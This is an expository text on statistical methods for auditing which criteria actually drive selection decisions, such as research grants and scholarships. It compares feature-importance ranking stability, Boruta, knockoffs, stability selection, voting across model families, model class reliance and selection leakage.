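Auditors often want to know whether a criterion's importance is zero. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* points out that the usual theory behind confidence intervals fails when the importance is zero, both for conditional importance and for dropping a criterion and retraining the model. An interval that includes zero is therefore poor evidence that a committee ignored the criterion.

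A badly fitted model adds another kind of error. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that the error in a drop-and-retrain score depends on how far the models fall short of the best possible ones. If the model without patents trains badly, patents will look important. Shapley values add up such errors over every set of features. The paper recommends combining several models into a better one and explaining that, rather than averaging the explanations of weaker models. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) builds statistical inference for drop-and-retrain scores into an ensemble whose members each train on a small part of the data.

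With near-duplicate features, even a large dataset may not give a stable ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete (ranking every feature with no ties). To see why, suppose two equally good models rank marks and exam in opposite orders. A stable ranking must be the same for both, so it is unfaithful to one of them unless it declares a tie.

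How often the order of two features flips depends on the average gap between their scores and on how much that gap varies between training runs. If the gap follows a bell curve and its average is half its standard deviation, about 31% of runs will reverse the order. If the features are equally important, half will.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. On one set of tumour data, they retrained a model 50 times and called a pair of features unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. They found that 41% of pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91% under permutation importance. Part of this instability came from testing each model on different cases. When they kept the test cases fixed in a similar experiment, the share of unstable pairs under SHAP fell from 37% to 23%.

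In one simulation, a lender had to give rejected applicants the main reason for the decision. Salary, bonus and other kinds of income were correlated with one another at 0.7. Of 6,602 rejected applicants, 43% would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 retrained models the lender used.

Caraker and colleagues conclude that checking a single model for reliance on a protected attribute amounts to a coin flip when another feature is similar and equally important. That is too strong for an audit of one model already in use because, as they acknowledge, a fixed model gives the same ranking of features every time, and that ranking can be faithful to the model. The result matters much more for surrogates, because an auditor who fits a surrogate to a committee's decisions could just as well have fitted a different one. Gouveia and colleagues fixed the random seeds of their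 models to make their results reproducible. This doesn't show how much the results would change with different seeds, although their four kinds of tree-based model give some idea.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting near-duplicate features as tied. Averaging over 25 models brought the flip rate below 1% on artificial data, but it was still 30% for the least stable pair of features in the tumour data. They also report a flip rate of zero with 50 models, but this means little because they trained only 50, so every average would contain the same models.

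Correlated features can still have stable importance rankings. In loan data from Lending Club, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and their order stayed stable. An auditor can test for stability by retraining a surrogate a few times with different seeds before deciding whether two criteria need to share a block.

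## Separating relevant criteria from noise

A feature that contains only noise rarely gets an importance score of exactly zero, so an auditor needs a rule for deciding which scores are large enough to count. Many common rules come from engineers who want an accurate model with few inputs. An auditor who uses them can wrongly report that a committee ignored a criterion.

### Every relevant criterion, not the smallest sufficient set

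In *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*, Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007) distinguish the "minimal-optimal" set, the smallest set of features that allows the best possible classification, from the "all-relevant" set, which contains every feature that carries information about the outcome, even if other features carry the same information. In one of their examples, the outcome depends on five features, and the data also include a noisy copy of each. The copies are clearly correlated with the outcome but don't improve predictions made with the originals. A classifier trained without the copies made fewer errors, so an engineer should leave them out. But in an audit, both the original and the copy may be written criteria, and dropping one would imply that the committee ignored it.

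Stepwise elimination can even discard a criterion that adds independent information. Suppose an auditor applies it to the foundation's scores, where marks and exam results nearly duplicate each other. The auditor keeps removing the feature whose removal loses the least variance, and stops when the next removal would lose more than 5%. Removing the exam loses 4%. After that, removing service would lose 21% and removing marks far more, so the auditor stops. The final list lacks one of the formula's three equal criteria, and whether marks or the exam is dropped depends only on chance variation in the sample.

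The lasso, a popular form of regression, chooses weights that minimise

error + *λ* × (sum of the sizes of the weights),

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Many weights end up at exactly zero. Weights of 1 and 1 for marks and exam incur the same penalty as weights of 2 and 0, so the only thing in favour of the true formula is a slightly better fit. In a noisy sample that advantage can easily disappear.

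With more data, backward elimination becomes more likely to discard a criterion that completely duplicates the others, because, as Nilsson and colleagues prove, it converges on the minimal-optimal set under mild conditions. Kursa and Rudnicki (2010), in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, conclude that a fall in accuracy after removing a feature shows that the feature matters, but the absence of a fall doesn't show that it is unimportant.

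Accuracy can also miss a relevant criterion even when no other feature duplicates it. In another example from Nilsson and colleagues, the chance of a positive outcome rises steadily from 0 to 50% as a feature increases. The best yes-or-no prediction is "no" at every value of the feature, so knowing the feature never changes the prediction. Awards that few people win can easily produce this pattern, which is a reason to measure importance with AUC.

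Finding every relevant feature is much harder than finding a sufficient set, because a feature may matter only in combination with certain others. Nilsson and colleagues prove that a method guaranteed to work in general has to try every combination. Testing just one of the 28 blocks in the Brazilian audit this way would require trying about 134 million combinations of the other 27, so practical methods use shortcuts.

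An all-relevant list can also include criteria that the committee never looked at but that correlate with those it used. Including these is safer than leaving out criteria the committee did use when it is accused of ignoring its own rules, but it can mislead someone trying to prove that an unstated factor influenced the results.

### Boruta, as the Brazilian audit adapted it

Kursa and Rudnicki designed Boruta, named after a Slavic god of the forest, to find all relevant features with a random forest. On an artificial dataset with 20 useful features and 480 noise features, it sorted all 500 correctly. Gouveia and colleagues chose it because they wanted to test every regulated criterion, including those that overlap with others. Their version works on feature blocks:

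1. Make a shadow of each block by shuffling its rows, so that each case receives the whole block from another case.
2. Train the classifier on the real and shadow blocks together.
3. Calculate the permutation importance of every block, real or shadow.
4. Record a "hit" for each real block that is more important than the best shadow block.
5. Repeat with new shadows, then count each block's hits.
6. Use a two-tailed binomial test to see whether each block's hit rate differs from 0.5.
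7. Adjust for testing many blocks at once, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.
8. Confirm blocks with significantly more hits than half, remove those with significantly fewer, and retry the undecided ones alongside the confirmed ones.
9. After a fixed number of iterations, reject whatever is still undecided.

With 28 blocks and a chosen level of 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th smallest with *k* × 0.05/28. It finds the largest *k* whose p-value is within this limit and accepts the blocks with the *k* smallest p-values. A p-value of 0.007 would therefore be small enough if at least three other blocks had smaller ones. According to *Effect of hyperparameters on variable selection in random forests* (2023), the standard version of Boruta uses the stricter Bonferroni correction, which here would accept a block only if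 its p-value were at most 0.05/28, or about 0.002.

Step 9 rejects features that are still undecided when the run ends, whereas the standard version marks them "tentative". Kursa and Rudnicki deliberately cut short a run on ozone data, which left two of the twelve features tentative. A slightly longer run confirmed one of them, with hits in 92% of its rounds. Step 9 would have rejected that feature after the shorter run. Kursa and Rudnicki suggest running the algorithm for longer or, failing that, comparing the feature's median score with the best shadow's. The median comparison gave the right answer in this case.

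Gouveia and colleagues don't report the number of rounds or the significance level. Eleven blocks, including patents and software, failed with every model, but without those two figures a reader can't tell which were clearly below the noise and which were still undecided when the rounds ended. The right finding for the undecided blocks is "undetermined".

Boruta's results also depend on the model it uses. The four-leaf tree in the scholarship example never used the exam, so the exam would never have scored a hit. Random forests reduce this problem by considering only a random selection of features at each split, so a redundant feature can be used when the one it duplicates is left out. Strobl and Zeileis (2008), in *Danger*, say that redundant features can then score as highly as the ones they duplicate. The number of features the audit's two forest models considered at each split was small,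 the square root of the total. Its two boosting models sampled 80% of the features, so they may have passed over more criteria that duplicated information in other blocks.

### What the p-value measures

Suppose a block beats the best shadow in 70% of rounds. The p-value depends on how long the auditor leaves the computer running:

| Rounds | Hits | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 35 | 0.007 |
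| 100 | 70 | 0.00008 |

All three rows use the same applicants and the same decisions. The extra rounds only reshuffle the shadows and retrain the model, so they give a more precise estimate of how often this block beats the best shadow in this dataset, but no more evidence about how the committee chooses people. With 10,000 rounds, even a hit rate of 52% would give a p-value below 0.0001, and a hit rate of 48% would be enough to reject the block.

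Strobl and Zeileis found a similar fault in an earlier test of feature importance in random forests. The test divided a feature's average importance by its standard error across the trees, so a user could make a feature significant by growing more trees. The test also lost power as the sample grew, and when the sample was large compared with the number of trees, no feature ever came out significant. They concluded that the test's significance results were invalid.

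Boruta's test is still a sensible way to decide when to stop shuffling. The evidence about the committee comes from the comparison with the shadows, because noise features match the outcome more closely by chance in a small dataset than in a large one. But the real block is never reshuffled, so if it is pure noise that happens to match the grant levels well, it keeps that match in every round. Suppose a noise block behaves like one of 28 independent shadows, except that its match stays fixed. It will beat the best shadow in most rounds if its match is closer than the best shadow's typically is, which happens for about 2.4% of useless blocks (1 − 0.5^(1/28)). More rounds will confirm these blocks more firmly.

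Repeated records of the same researcher can lower the threshold further, because the CV and grant level are similar each time. Shuffling individual records scatters those similar rows across different people, so the shadow features are less likely than a real noise feature to match by chance. Keeping each researcher's records together when shuffling would make the comparison fairer.

Extra computing doesn't have this effect on an ordinary permutation test, like the one on volunteering hours. In a version that *ShadowVIMP* describes, the auditor retrains the forest after each shuffle, and the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the shuffled feature is more important than the real one was. If that share is 3%, it will stay near 3% however many more shuffles the auditor runs.

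### What a rejection means

To score a hit, a noise block has to beat the best of all the shadows. If it is interchangeable with 28 shadow blocks, it has one chance in 29 of coming first, so its expected hit rate is about 3.4%. Gouveia and colleagues, however, treat one half as the hit rate of a noise block. Boruta will reject a block with a hit rate of 30%, even though that is far above 3.4%.

Suppose each shadow's importance, measured in AUC, varies between rounds with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.001. A weak but genuine criterion has the same standard deviation and a mean of 0.0015. It beats its own shadow in about 86% of rounds, but it beats the best of 28 shadows in only 32%. After 100 rounds it has about 32 hits, where noise would average three or four. The p-value is 0.0004, so the auditor rejects the genuine criterion.

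A rejection therefore means that the criterion was usually less important than the highest-scoring noise. This may show that the criterion had little visible effect on the levels, but it doesn't show that the committee ignored it. The Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment doesn't help, because it limits mistakes about whether a hit rate is above or below one half. Publishing the hit rates would let readers distinguish a patent block at 3% from one at 40%.

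### Knockoffs

Shuffling also makes it too easy for an irrelevant feature to score higher than the shadows when features are correlated. A shuffled copy of "years since the doctorate" is unrelated to papers or supervisions, but the real feature is correlated with both. It can therefore score as important even if the committee considered only papers and supervisions.

Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, compared two kinds of controls in a simulation with 300 cases and 100 features. Every pair of features had a correlation of 0.3, and only 30 features affected the outcome. The target was a false discovery rate of at most 20%, where the rate is the average share of selected features that don't affect the outcome. The rate was 45.61% with shuffled copies of the features as controls and 12.29% with the copies that Barber and Candès call knockoffs.

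Their method has three steps:

1. Build a knockoff of each feature without looking at the outcome. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the originals do, and each has the same correlations with the other original features as the feature it copies.
2. Train a model on the originals and knockoffs together. Give each pair a score *W*, which is positive if the original was more important and negative if the knockoff was. The size of *W* depends on how important the winner was.
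3. Find the smallest threshold *t* for which

(1 + number of scores at or below −*t*) / (number of scores at or above *t*)

is no larger than the target rate, and select the features that score at least *t*.

A useless feature is as likely to be rated less important than its knockoff as more important, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive scores belong to useless features.

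The 1 in the formula is a drawback when there are few criteria. The fraction can't meet a 10% target unless the method selects at least ten features. Applied to the 28 blocks, the method would select either at least ten or none, so it could never produce a list as short as the six blocks that passed with all four models in the 1A task.

Knockoffs also test for something narrower than Boruta does. They treat a feature as irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features, even if it is closely related to the outcome. If the foundation used only marks, knockoffs should exclude the exam, whereas Boruta may include it. But knockoffs could easily miss both marks and exam if the foundation used both. If the two have a correlation of 0.9 and are treated equally, each knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original, so the original can't appear much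 more important than its knockoff.

The original guarantee holds for linear models with normally distributed errors and more cases than features. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) extends it to any relationship between the features and the outcome, but requires the exact joint distribution of the features, which nobody has for academic CVs. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) shows that the false discovery rate rises in proportion to the errors in estimating that distribution. Features such as patent counts, which are zero for many people and large for a few, would be hard to imitate well.

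### Stability selection and resampling

Neither Boruta's rounds nor a single set of knockoffs shows whether different applicants would produce the same list of features. To address this with the method in *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008), the auditor draws perhaps 100 random halves of the data, runs a selection method on each, and keeps the features selected in at least a chosen share of them, usually between 60% and 90%.

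Under certain assumptions, the expected number of false selections is at most

*q*² / ((2*π* − 1) × *p*),

where *q* is the average number of features selected from each half, *π* is the required share, and *p* is the total number of features. If each half of the Brazilian data yielded six of the 28 blocks and the auditor required 90%, the limit would be 36/(0.8 × 28), or about 1.6 false blocks. That is a weak guarantee for a list of about six.

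The original proof assumes that the method is equally likely to select any noise feature and that it does no worse than random guessing. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) credits Shah and Samworth with error limits that need neither assumption. In *Variable selection with error control* (2011), they draw the subsets in pairs, and the two subsets in each pair don't overlap.

Stability selection doesn't help when the underlying method chooses between duplicate criteria. If the lasso picks marks in half the subsets and the exam in the other half, each has a selection rate of 50%, and an auditor who requires 60% discards both. Grouping the duplicates in a block before running the selection avoids this.

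An auditor can also rerun all of Boruta on resampled applicants and report how often each block passes. For the Brazilian data, the auditor should sample by researcher and keep each researcher's records together, because knockoffs and stability selection both assume independent cases, and records from the same person are not independent.

| Method | What it controls | What it assumes | Main cost |
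|---|---|---|---|
| Boruta | Mistakes about whether a block beats the best shadow more than half the time | The model gives credit to overlapping features | One training run per round |
| Knockoffs | Expected share of selected features that add nothing to the others | Independent cases and a known distribution of features (or a linear model) | Building good copies |
| Stability selection | Expected number of false selections | Independent cases, plus the conditions of the chosen error limit | About 100 runs of the selection method |
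| Boruta on resampled applicants | No guaranteed error rate | The resampled people resemble others who might have applied | Rounds multiplied by the number of samples |

Published comparisons disagree about which method is best, partly because they use different criteria. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* (Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak, 2017) found Boruta the most powerful of several forest-based methods in simulations. *Nonparametric IPSS* (Melikechi, Dunson and Miller, 2024) found that Boruta often selected many false positives, while knockoffs and stability selection found few of the true features. These results are compatible, since a method with a lenient threshold selects more true features and more false ones. Some of Boruta's false positives may also be features correlated with the true ones, which an all-relevant method is supposed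 to keep.

Melikechi and colleagues propose a version of stability selection that has tighter error limits and works with importance scores from tree models. In their own tests, it balanced true and false selections better than 12 other methods and took under 20 seconds on a laptop for 500 cases and 5,000 features. *Model Selection for SLOPE Models* (2026) found that knockoffs had the lowest false discovery rate in simulations using the lasso on 100 cases and 500 features. Neither setting closely resembles an audit with 28 blocks, where missing a criterion can lead to a false accusation. *A comparison of random forest variable selection methods for regression modeling* ranks Boruta among the best of 13 methods on 59 datasets, but it ranks them by how well the selected features predict, which doesn't show whether they are the right features.

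Knockoffs can also give different lists on the same data because they are generated randomly. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) isolates this effect by repeating only the selection on the same dataset. A method that averages over many sets of knockoffs still gave unstable results when the features were strongly correlated. An auditor could use the same design to separate the two sources of uncertainty in Boruta by repeating it on the same researchers with new random seeds, then on resampled researchers with the seed fixed.

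The second part would be practical for the Brazilian audit. If Boruta took 50 rounds for each of four models on each of two tasks, one complete pass would need 400 training runs, and repeating it on 100 samples of researchers would need 40,000. At one second per run, that is about 11 hours on a single processor, and the samples can run in parallel.

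## What agreement between different kinds of model shows

Repeating a selection on resampled researchers shows whether the list of criteria depends on which researchers are in the data. The list may also depend on the kind of model, because a random forest and a boosted model can make equally good predictions from different features. An auditor can check this by running the same selection with several kinds of model and keeping a consensus set of the features that are relevant in all or most of them.

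### Building a consensus set

1. Choose model families that work in different ways, and check that each predicts reasonably well.
2. Run the same selection on each model, using the same records, folds, feature blocks and importance measure.
3. Fix the voting rule before seeing any results, and decide how to treat ties.
4. Publish the whole vote table, including which model voted for which feature.

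An auditor who sees the votes before choosing the rule can pick whichever rule gives the answer they want. Setting a threshold in advance prevents this. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), for example, describes software for stability selection with a default threshold of 70%.

Votes can also be weighted. *Optimizing Prognostic Biomarker Discovery in Pancreatic Cancer Through Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection* (2025) treats each combination of a model and a subsample of the data as a voter. More accurate voters get more weight, and the more features a voter selects, the less weight its vote adds to each. This works well for finding a few useful biomarkers, but in an audit it would penalise a model for detecting more of the written criteria.

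### How the voting rule changes the Brazilian result

The four tree-based models in the Brazilian audit agreed on 22 of the 28 blocks when separating level 1 from level 2, and on 25 when identifying 1A researchers. These are the blocks on which they disagreed:

| Task and block | Random Forest | Extra Trees | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1 against level 2** | | | | |
| Undergraduate research supervisions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
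| Postdoctoral supervisions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lines of research | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Peer review for journals | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Advisory committees | No | Yes | No | No |
| Conference papers | No | No | Yes | No |
| **1A against the rest** | | | | |
| Doctoral supervisions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lines of research | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Awards and honours | No | No | Yes | Yes |

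The number of relevant blocks depends on how many votes a block needs:

| Votes required | Level 1 against level 2 | 1A against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 10 | 6 |
| Three | 11 | 6 |
| Two | 14 | 9 |
| One | 16 | 9 |

Gouveia and colleagues discuss their results under unanimity and under a looser "majority-vote" rule. They say the looser rule adds lines of research, which received only two of the four votes in each task, so their majority evidently includes ties. Under a strict majority, lines of research would fail in both tasks, and so would awards, although awards are a written criterion and half the models found them relevant at 1A.

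### What a vote protects against

Voting among several kinds of model protects an audit from findings that only one algorithm produces. If Gouveia and colleagues had used only XGBoost, they would have reported that conference papers help to separate level 1 from level 2, which none of the other three models supports. The models differed much more in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), which trained several classifiers to detect machine-written peer reviews. On a scale from 0 to 1, the importance of uniform language was about 0.96 in logistic regression and 0.03 in XGBoost, so an auditor's conclusion about that feature would have depended on which of the two they used.

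The protection depends on how independent the models' mistakes are. Suppose each of four models detects a genuine criterion 80% of the time and accepts a useless one 5% of the time. The next table compares four independent models with two pairs in which both models always give the same answer.

| Votes required | Genuine criterion kept, independent models | Useless one accepted, independent models | Genuine criterion kept, two pairs | Useless one accepted, two pairs |
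|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 41% | 0.0006% | 64% | 0.25% |
| Three | 82% | 0.05% | 64% | 0.25% |
| Two | 97% | 1.4% | 96% | 9.8% |

Requiring every model to find a criterion relevant almost never lets a useless one through if the models are independent, but it rules out a genuine one more than half the time. The rule therefore works well for claiming that an unstated factor influenced the selections, but not for claiming that a committee ignored a stated criterion. To claim that a criterion was ignored, an auditor should require that no model found it relevant. In the Brazilian audit, patents and software meet this stricter test, but awards and conference papers don't.

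### Four models, two families

The Brazilian votes look more like the votes of two pairs than of four independent models. In the 1A task, Random Forest and Extra Trees passed exactly the same blocks, and XGBoost and LightGBM also matched each other exactly. In all six ties across the two tasks, the two forests voted one way and the two boosting models voted the other. Over both tasks, models from the same family disagreed in about 3% of comparisons, and models from different families in about 13%.

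Part of the reason may be how the two families treat overlapping features. For two equally useful features with correlation *ρ*, Caraker and colleagues derive that a boosted model gives the feature it happens to use first about

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

times as much credit as the other. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is more than five to one. In a random forest, the two features' shares become more equal as the number of trees grows. This could explain why only the forests passed three of the supervision blocks, since supervisions overlap with seniority and with one another. It doesn't explain why only the boosting models passed lines of research and awards.

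*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found the same division on a larger scale. The study trained XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost (another boosting method), Random Forest and logistic regression on 24 datasets. For cases where all five models made the same prediction, it compared how SHAP ranked the features behind each model's prediction. Across 93,510 comparisons, the average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

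| Pair of models | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two boosting models | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Random Forest and a boosting model | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Logistic regression and a tree-based model | 0.40 to 0.43 |

In US census data, XGBoost's income predictions were mostly attributed to marital status, relationship and occupation, while the same predictions from logistic regression were mostly attributed to education, sex and age. An auditor checking for reliance on sex could reach opposite conclusions from the two models.

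Thackshanaramana argues that the kind of model causes the gap, because trees can represent interactions between features and linear models can't. The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Logistic regression was about three percentage points less accurate than the others, so some of the disagreement may come from its poorer fit. The paper also concludes that randomness in training explains none of the gap, because XGBoost models trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly. But XGBoost uses no random sampling by default, so these were probably the same model trained twice. In a separate comparison, neural networks agreed with one another only slightly more (0.55) than with trees or linear models (0.51).

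Gouveia and colleagues wrote that consistent selection by simpler linear models would further support their findings, but they ran the selection only on the four tree-based models. If a linear model had also selected a block, that would have been informative, particularly where the forests and boosting models gave different results. A linear model's failure to find a signal would have proved little.

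All four models learned from the same CVs, and none had the research proposals, so their agreement that patents are irrelevant is closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If researchers leave patents off their CVs, patents will appear irrelevant in a forest, a linear model and a neural network alike. A useless feature that happens to match the grant levels among these researchers can likewise appear important in every model. Adding more kinds of model would not fix these problems in the data.

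### Experiments on agreement

Models can also appear to disagree because the auditor measures feature importance differently in each one. In *The impact of feature importance methods on the interpretation of defect classifiers*, Rajbahadur, Wang and colleagues studied models that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. They used data from 18 software projects and six classifiers, but dropped one classifier because it predicted poorly. They had already removed strongly correlated features.

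When Rajbahadur and colleagues ranked features by each classifier's built-in importance score, the five remaining classifiers did not all rank the same feature first for any of the 18 projects. Their full rankings agreed strongly for only two. When the researchers instead applied SHAP and permutation importance to the same classifier, the two methods nearly always produced similar rankings. The built-in scores differ both in how they define importance and in which model they describe, so this experiment can't show how much of the disagreement came from the models. This is a good reason to use the same importance measure for every model in a vote.

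Rajbahadur and colleagues then created 1,500 artificial cases with five useful features and six noise features. When the formula for the outcome only added the useful features together, every method ranked the same three features highest, in the same order. When they added products of pairs of features to the formula, no feature was in the top three on every built-in score, although SHAP and permutation importance still agreed with each other. Selection rules often contain such interactions. For instance, if patents count only for applicants with at least five articles, the value of a patent depends on the number of articles.

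Agreement can also increase for bad reasons. In *I Choose You*, Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025) tested whether choosing ten features before training makes two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, agree more often. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. They tried six ways of choosing the features and measured how closely the two methods' lists of the top five features matched.

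On artificial data with many duplicated features, keeping one feature from each correlated group improved agreement the most. On data with many useless features, the same approach reduced agreement because it kept some of them. When Dietz and colleagues increased the number of informative features, choosing ten at random produced the best agreement on the order of the top features, but accuracy fell sharply. They suggest that a poor choice may leave one strong feature among several weak ones, which makes it easy for both methods to identify.

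Results on three real network-attack datasets were mixed. In one, cutting about 70 features to ten usually improved agreement only slightly, and the feature-selection method that improved it most for a neural network also reduced the network's performance by roughly 5%. In another, the two methods already agreed well, and selecting features sometimes made them agree less. A rise in agreement after shortening a list of criteria is therefore poor evidence that the list is right, and the auditor should at least report accuracy alongside agreement.

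A more varied set of measures can help, but it can still favour proxies. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, compared random-forest importance, logistic regression coefficients, a chi-square test and mutual information (a measure of how much one variable reveals about another). The same feature ranked first on the first three measures and third on mutual information, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of tree models. But the chi-square test and mutual information assess each feature on its own, so they also give high scores to proxies. In the Brazilian data, years since the doctorate would probably do well on all four measures even if the committee never looked at it.

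### Model class reliance

A vote covers only the models that the auditor happened to train. Many others might predict just as well, and some of them may not use a feature that all the trained models use. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, therefore propose measuring the range of reliance across every good model of a chosen type. They begin with the reliance of a single model:

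model reliance = error after scrambling the feature / error before.

A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the error. Subtracting the errors instead of dividing them gives permutation importance, for which no reliance is 0. The range is then calculated as follows:

1. Choose a class of models, such as all linear models, and a reference model that predicts well.
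2. Choose a margin, and count a model as good if its error exceeds the reference model's by no more than that margin.
3. Find the lowest and highest reliance on the feature among all the good models.

These two values are the ends of the model class reliance for that feature. In the scholarship example, the foundation adds up marks, exam results and service, and marks and exam results have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose an auditor knows the scores but not the formula, considers every linear formula, and allows an error of up to 4% of the variance in the scores. With reliance measured as a difference, the ranges are:

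| Feature | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| School marks | 0 | 7.4 |
| National exam | 0 | 7.4 |
| Service | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Marks and exam as one block | 5.9 | 9.3 |

The formula "1.9 × exam + service" is just accurate enough to qualify and doesn't use marks, so the range for marks starts at zero. Every qualifying formula has to use service and at least one of marks and exam results.

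A range that includes zero means the auditor can explain the selections well without the feature, but whoever made the selections may still have used it. In this example, the foundation's own formula has a reliance of 2 on marks. The right finding for marks alone is "undetermined". Fisher and colleagues say that a feature is dispensable when the *upper* end of its range is low, because then no good model relies on it much. Only a range like this supports a finding of "stated but apparently unused". If the lower end is clearly above zero, every good model in the class relies on the feature, which is much stronger evidence than unanimous agreement among four trained models.

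The range matters mainly for surrogates, since an auditor who can test the selection model itself can measure its reliance directly.

The finding can depend on the margin, so the auditor should set it in advance, as with a voting rule. If the auditor of the scholarship scores allows an error of only 1% of the variance, the range for marks narrows to about 0.6 to 4.3 and no longer includes zero. The range also depends on the class of models, since a range for linear models doesn't cover good models with interactions. Impossible applicants can distort the range, as they distort permutation importance. Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version that avoids them, but its ranges are usually closer to no reliance.

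*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) criticises model class reliance for showing only which importance values are possible, without estimating the importance itself. It proposes reporting a distribution of importance instead. In the scholarship example, the range of 0 to 7.4 doesn't show whether most good formulas depend on marks or hardly any do.

### Finding the good models

The range can be calculated exactly for linear models in practice, but Fisher and colleagues describe doing so for neural networks as an open problem. For small decision trees, *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) finds the range by listing every good tree, measuring how much each one relies on a feature, and taking the lowest and highest values.

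A sample of good models may be enough to rank the features. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the feature ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from about 10,000 good trees, using a measure of agreement that runs from −1 to 1. Agreement was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on a banking dataset, where the two rankings were almost unrelated. When the best 100 trees were used instead of one, agreement rose to 0.89 on the diabetes dataset and 0.64 on the banking dataset.

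Auditors can also count how many good models use each feature. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) does this for linear-type models limited to a few features each. Some features appear in nearly all the good models. A feature that appears in only some of them may have a correlated substitute, which can mean that two criteria overlap. The auditor should check for a substitute before concluding that a criterion is weak.

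### Applying the range to a secret model

Fisher and colleagues applied model class reliance to COMPAS, using the violence scores of 3,373 defendants from Broward County. They considered models that predict the scores from age, previous offences, whether the current charge was a felony, race and sex. They calculated how much such models could rely on race and sex while still predicting well. They concluded that race, sex and their unrecorded proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score.

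This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. Fisher and colleagues tested the effect of a similar assumption in simulations by fitting straight-line models to increasingly curved data. At moderate curvature, their intervals contained the true reliance as often as they should, while ordinary intervals began to fail. At higher curvature, both failed. Their intervals were typically two to four times as wide as ordinary ones, so an auditor using them will reach a definite finding less often.

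The true selection rule may also use information that is missing from all of the auditor's models. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends the approach to unrecorded variables by using a wider error margin. For the Brazilian grants, that margin would have to allow for the influence of the research proposals, which nobody can estimate from the CVs.

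## Testing whether a shorter list of criteria does as well

Once auditors have a consensus set of features, they usually retrain the models on those features alone and check whether accuracy falls. Gouveia and colleagues did this, and the result is their main evidence that the effective criteria are narrower than the written ones. But auditors can easily run this comparison in a way that hides a loss of accuracy.

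### A sound test

1. Decide in advance how to select the features, how to measure accuracy, and how large a loss is acceptable. This largest acceptable loss is the margin.
2. Divide the people into folds, so that all of a person's records are in the same fold.
3. Set one fold aside and run the whole selection on the others, including any vote among models.
4. On those same folds, train one model on all the features and another on the selected ones. Test both on the fold set aside and record the difference in AUC.
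5. Repeat this for every fold, then check whether the differences rule out a loss as large as the margin. This is a non-inferiority test.

The selection in step 3 may produce a different list in each fold, as *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) points out. For example, awards might be on the list in three folds out of five. The test therefore evaluates the method of shortening the list, not one particular list. To produce a list for publication, the auditor runs the method once more on all the data and reports how many of the folds' lists included each criterion.

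An auditor can test one fixed list if it comes from outside the test data, such as from an agency's proposal or the grants of earlier years. If it comes from earlier grants, the test should leave out anyone who also appears in those years.

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) illustrates step 2 with invented results for 30 people with 20 brain recordings each. The model is right 97% of the time when each person's recordings are spread across the folds, and 71% when all 20 stay in the same fold. The Brazilian audit avoided this inflated accuracy by using grouped folds.

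Repeated records also affect the margin of error. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) simulated people with 100 to 300 records each. When the records were strongly correlated, 95% confidence intervals calculated as if they were independent sometimes contained the true value less than 20% of the time. Grant holders have far fewer records each, so the error would be smaller, but an auditor should still count researchers rather than records.

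### Selecting features on all the data

Suppose the foundation selects features using all 5,000 applications, then uses cross-validation to compare the full and reduced models. Some useless features match the awards by luck. Selection is likely to keep those whose match holds in every fold and drop those whose match fails in one. When the reduced model is tested on that fold, it lacks some of the features that would have worsened its predictions there, while the full model still has them all. This unfair advantage, known as selection leakage, can hide a real loss in performance.

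Baygin and colleagues construct an extreme example with 60 cases, 10,000 features of pure noise and random labels. Selecting the best features on all 60 cases before cross-validation gives 93.3% accuracy, while selecting them separately within each training fold gives 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

Measured effects are usually much smaller. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) added at least 150 noise features to each of eight datasets and kept no more than 25 features in total. Selecting features on all the data raised the AUC by 0.019 on average, with increases of about 0.025 for logistic regression and 0.007 for random forests, which may be better at ignoring useless features. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found a negligible effect at the usual number of features, but an average increase of 0.018 in 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten cases.

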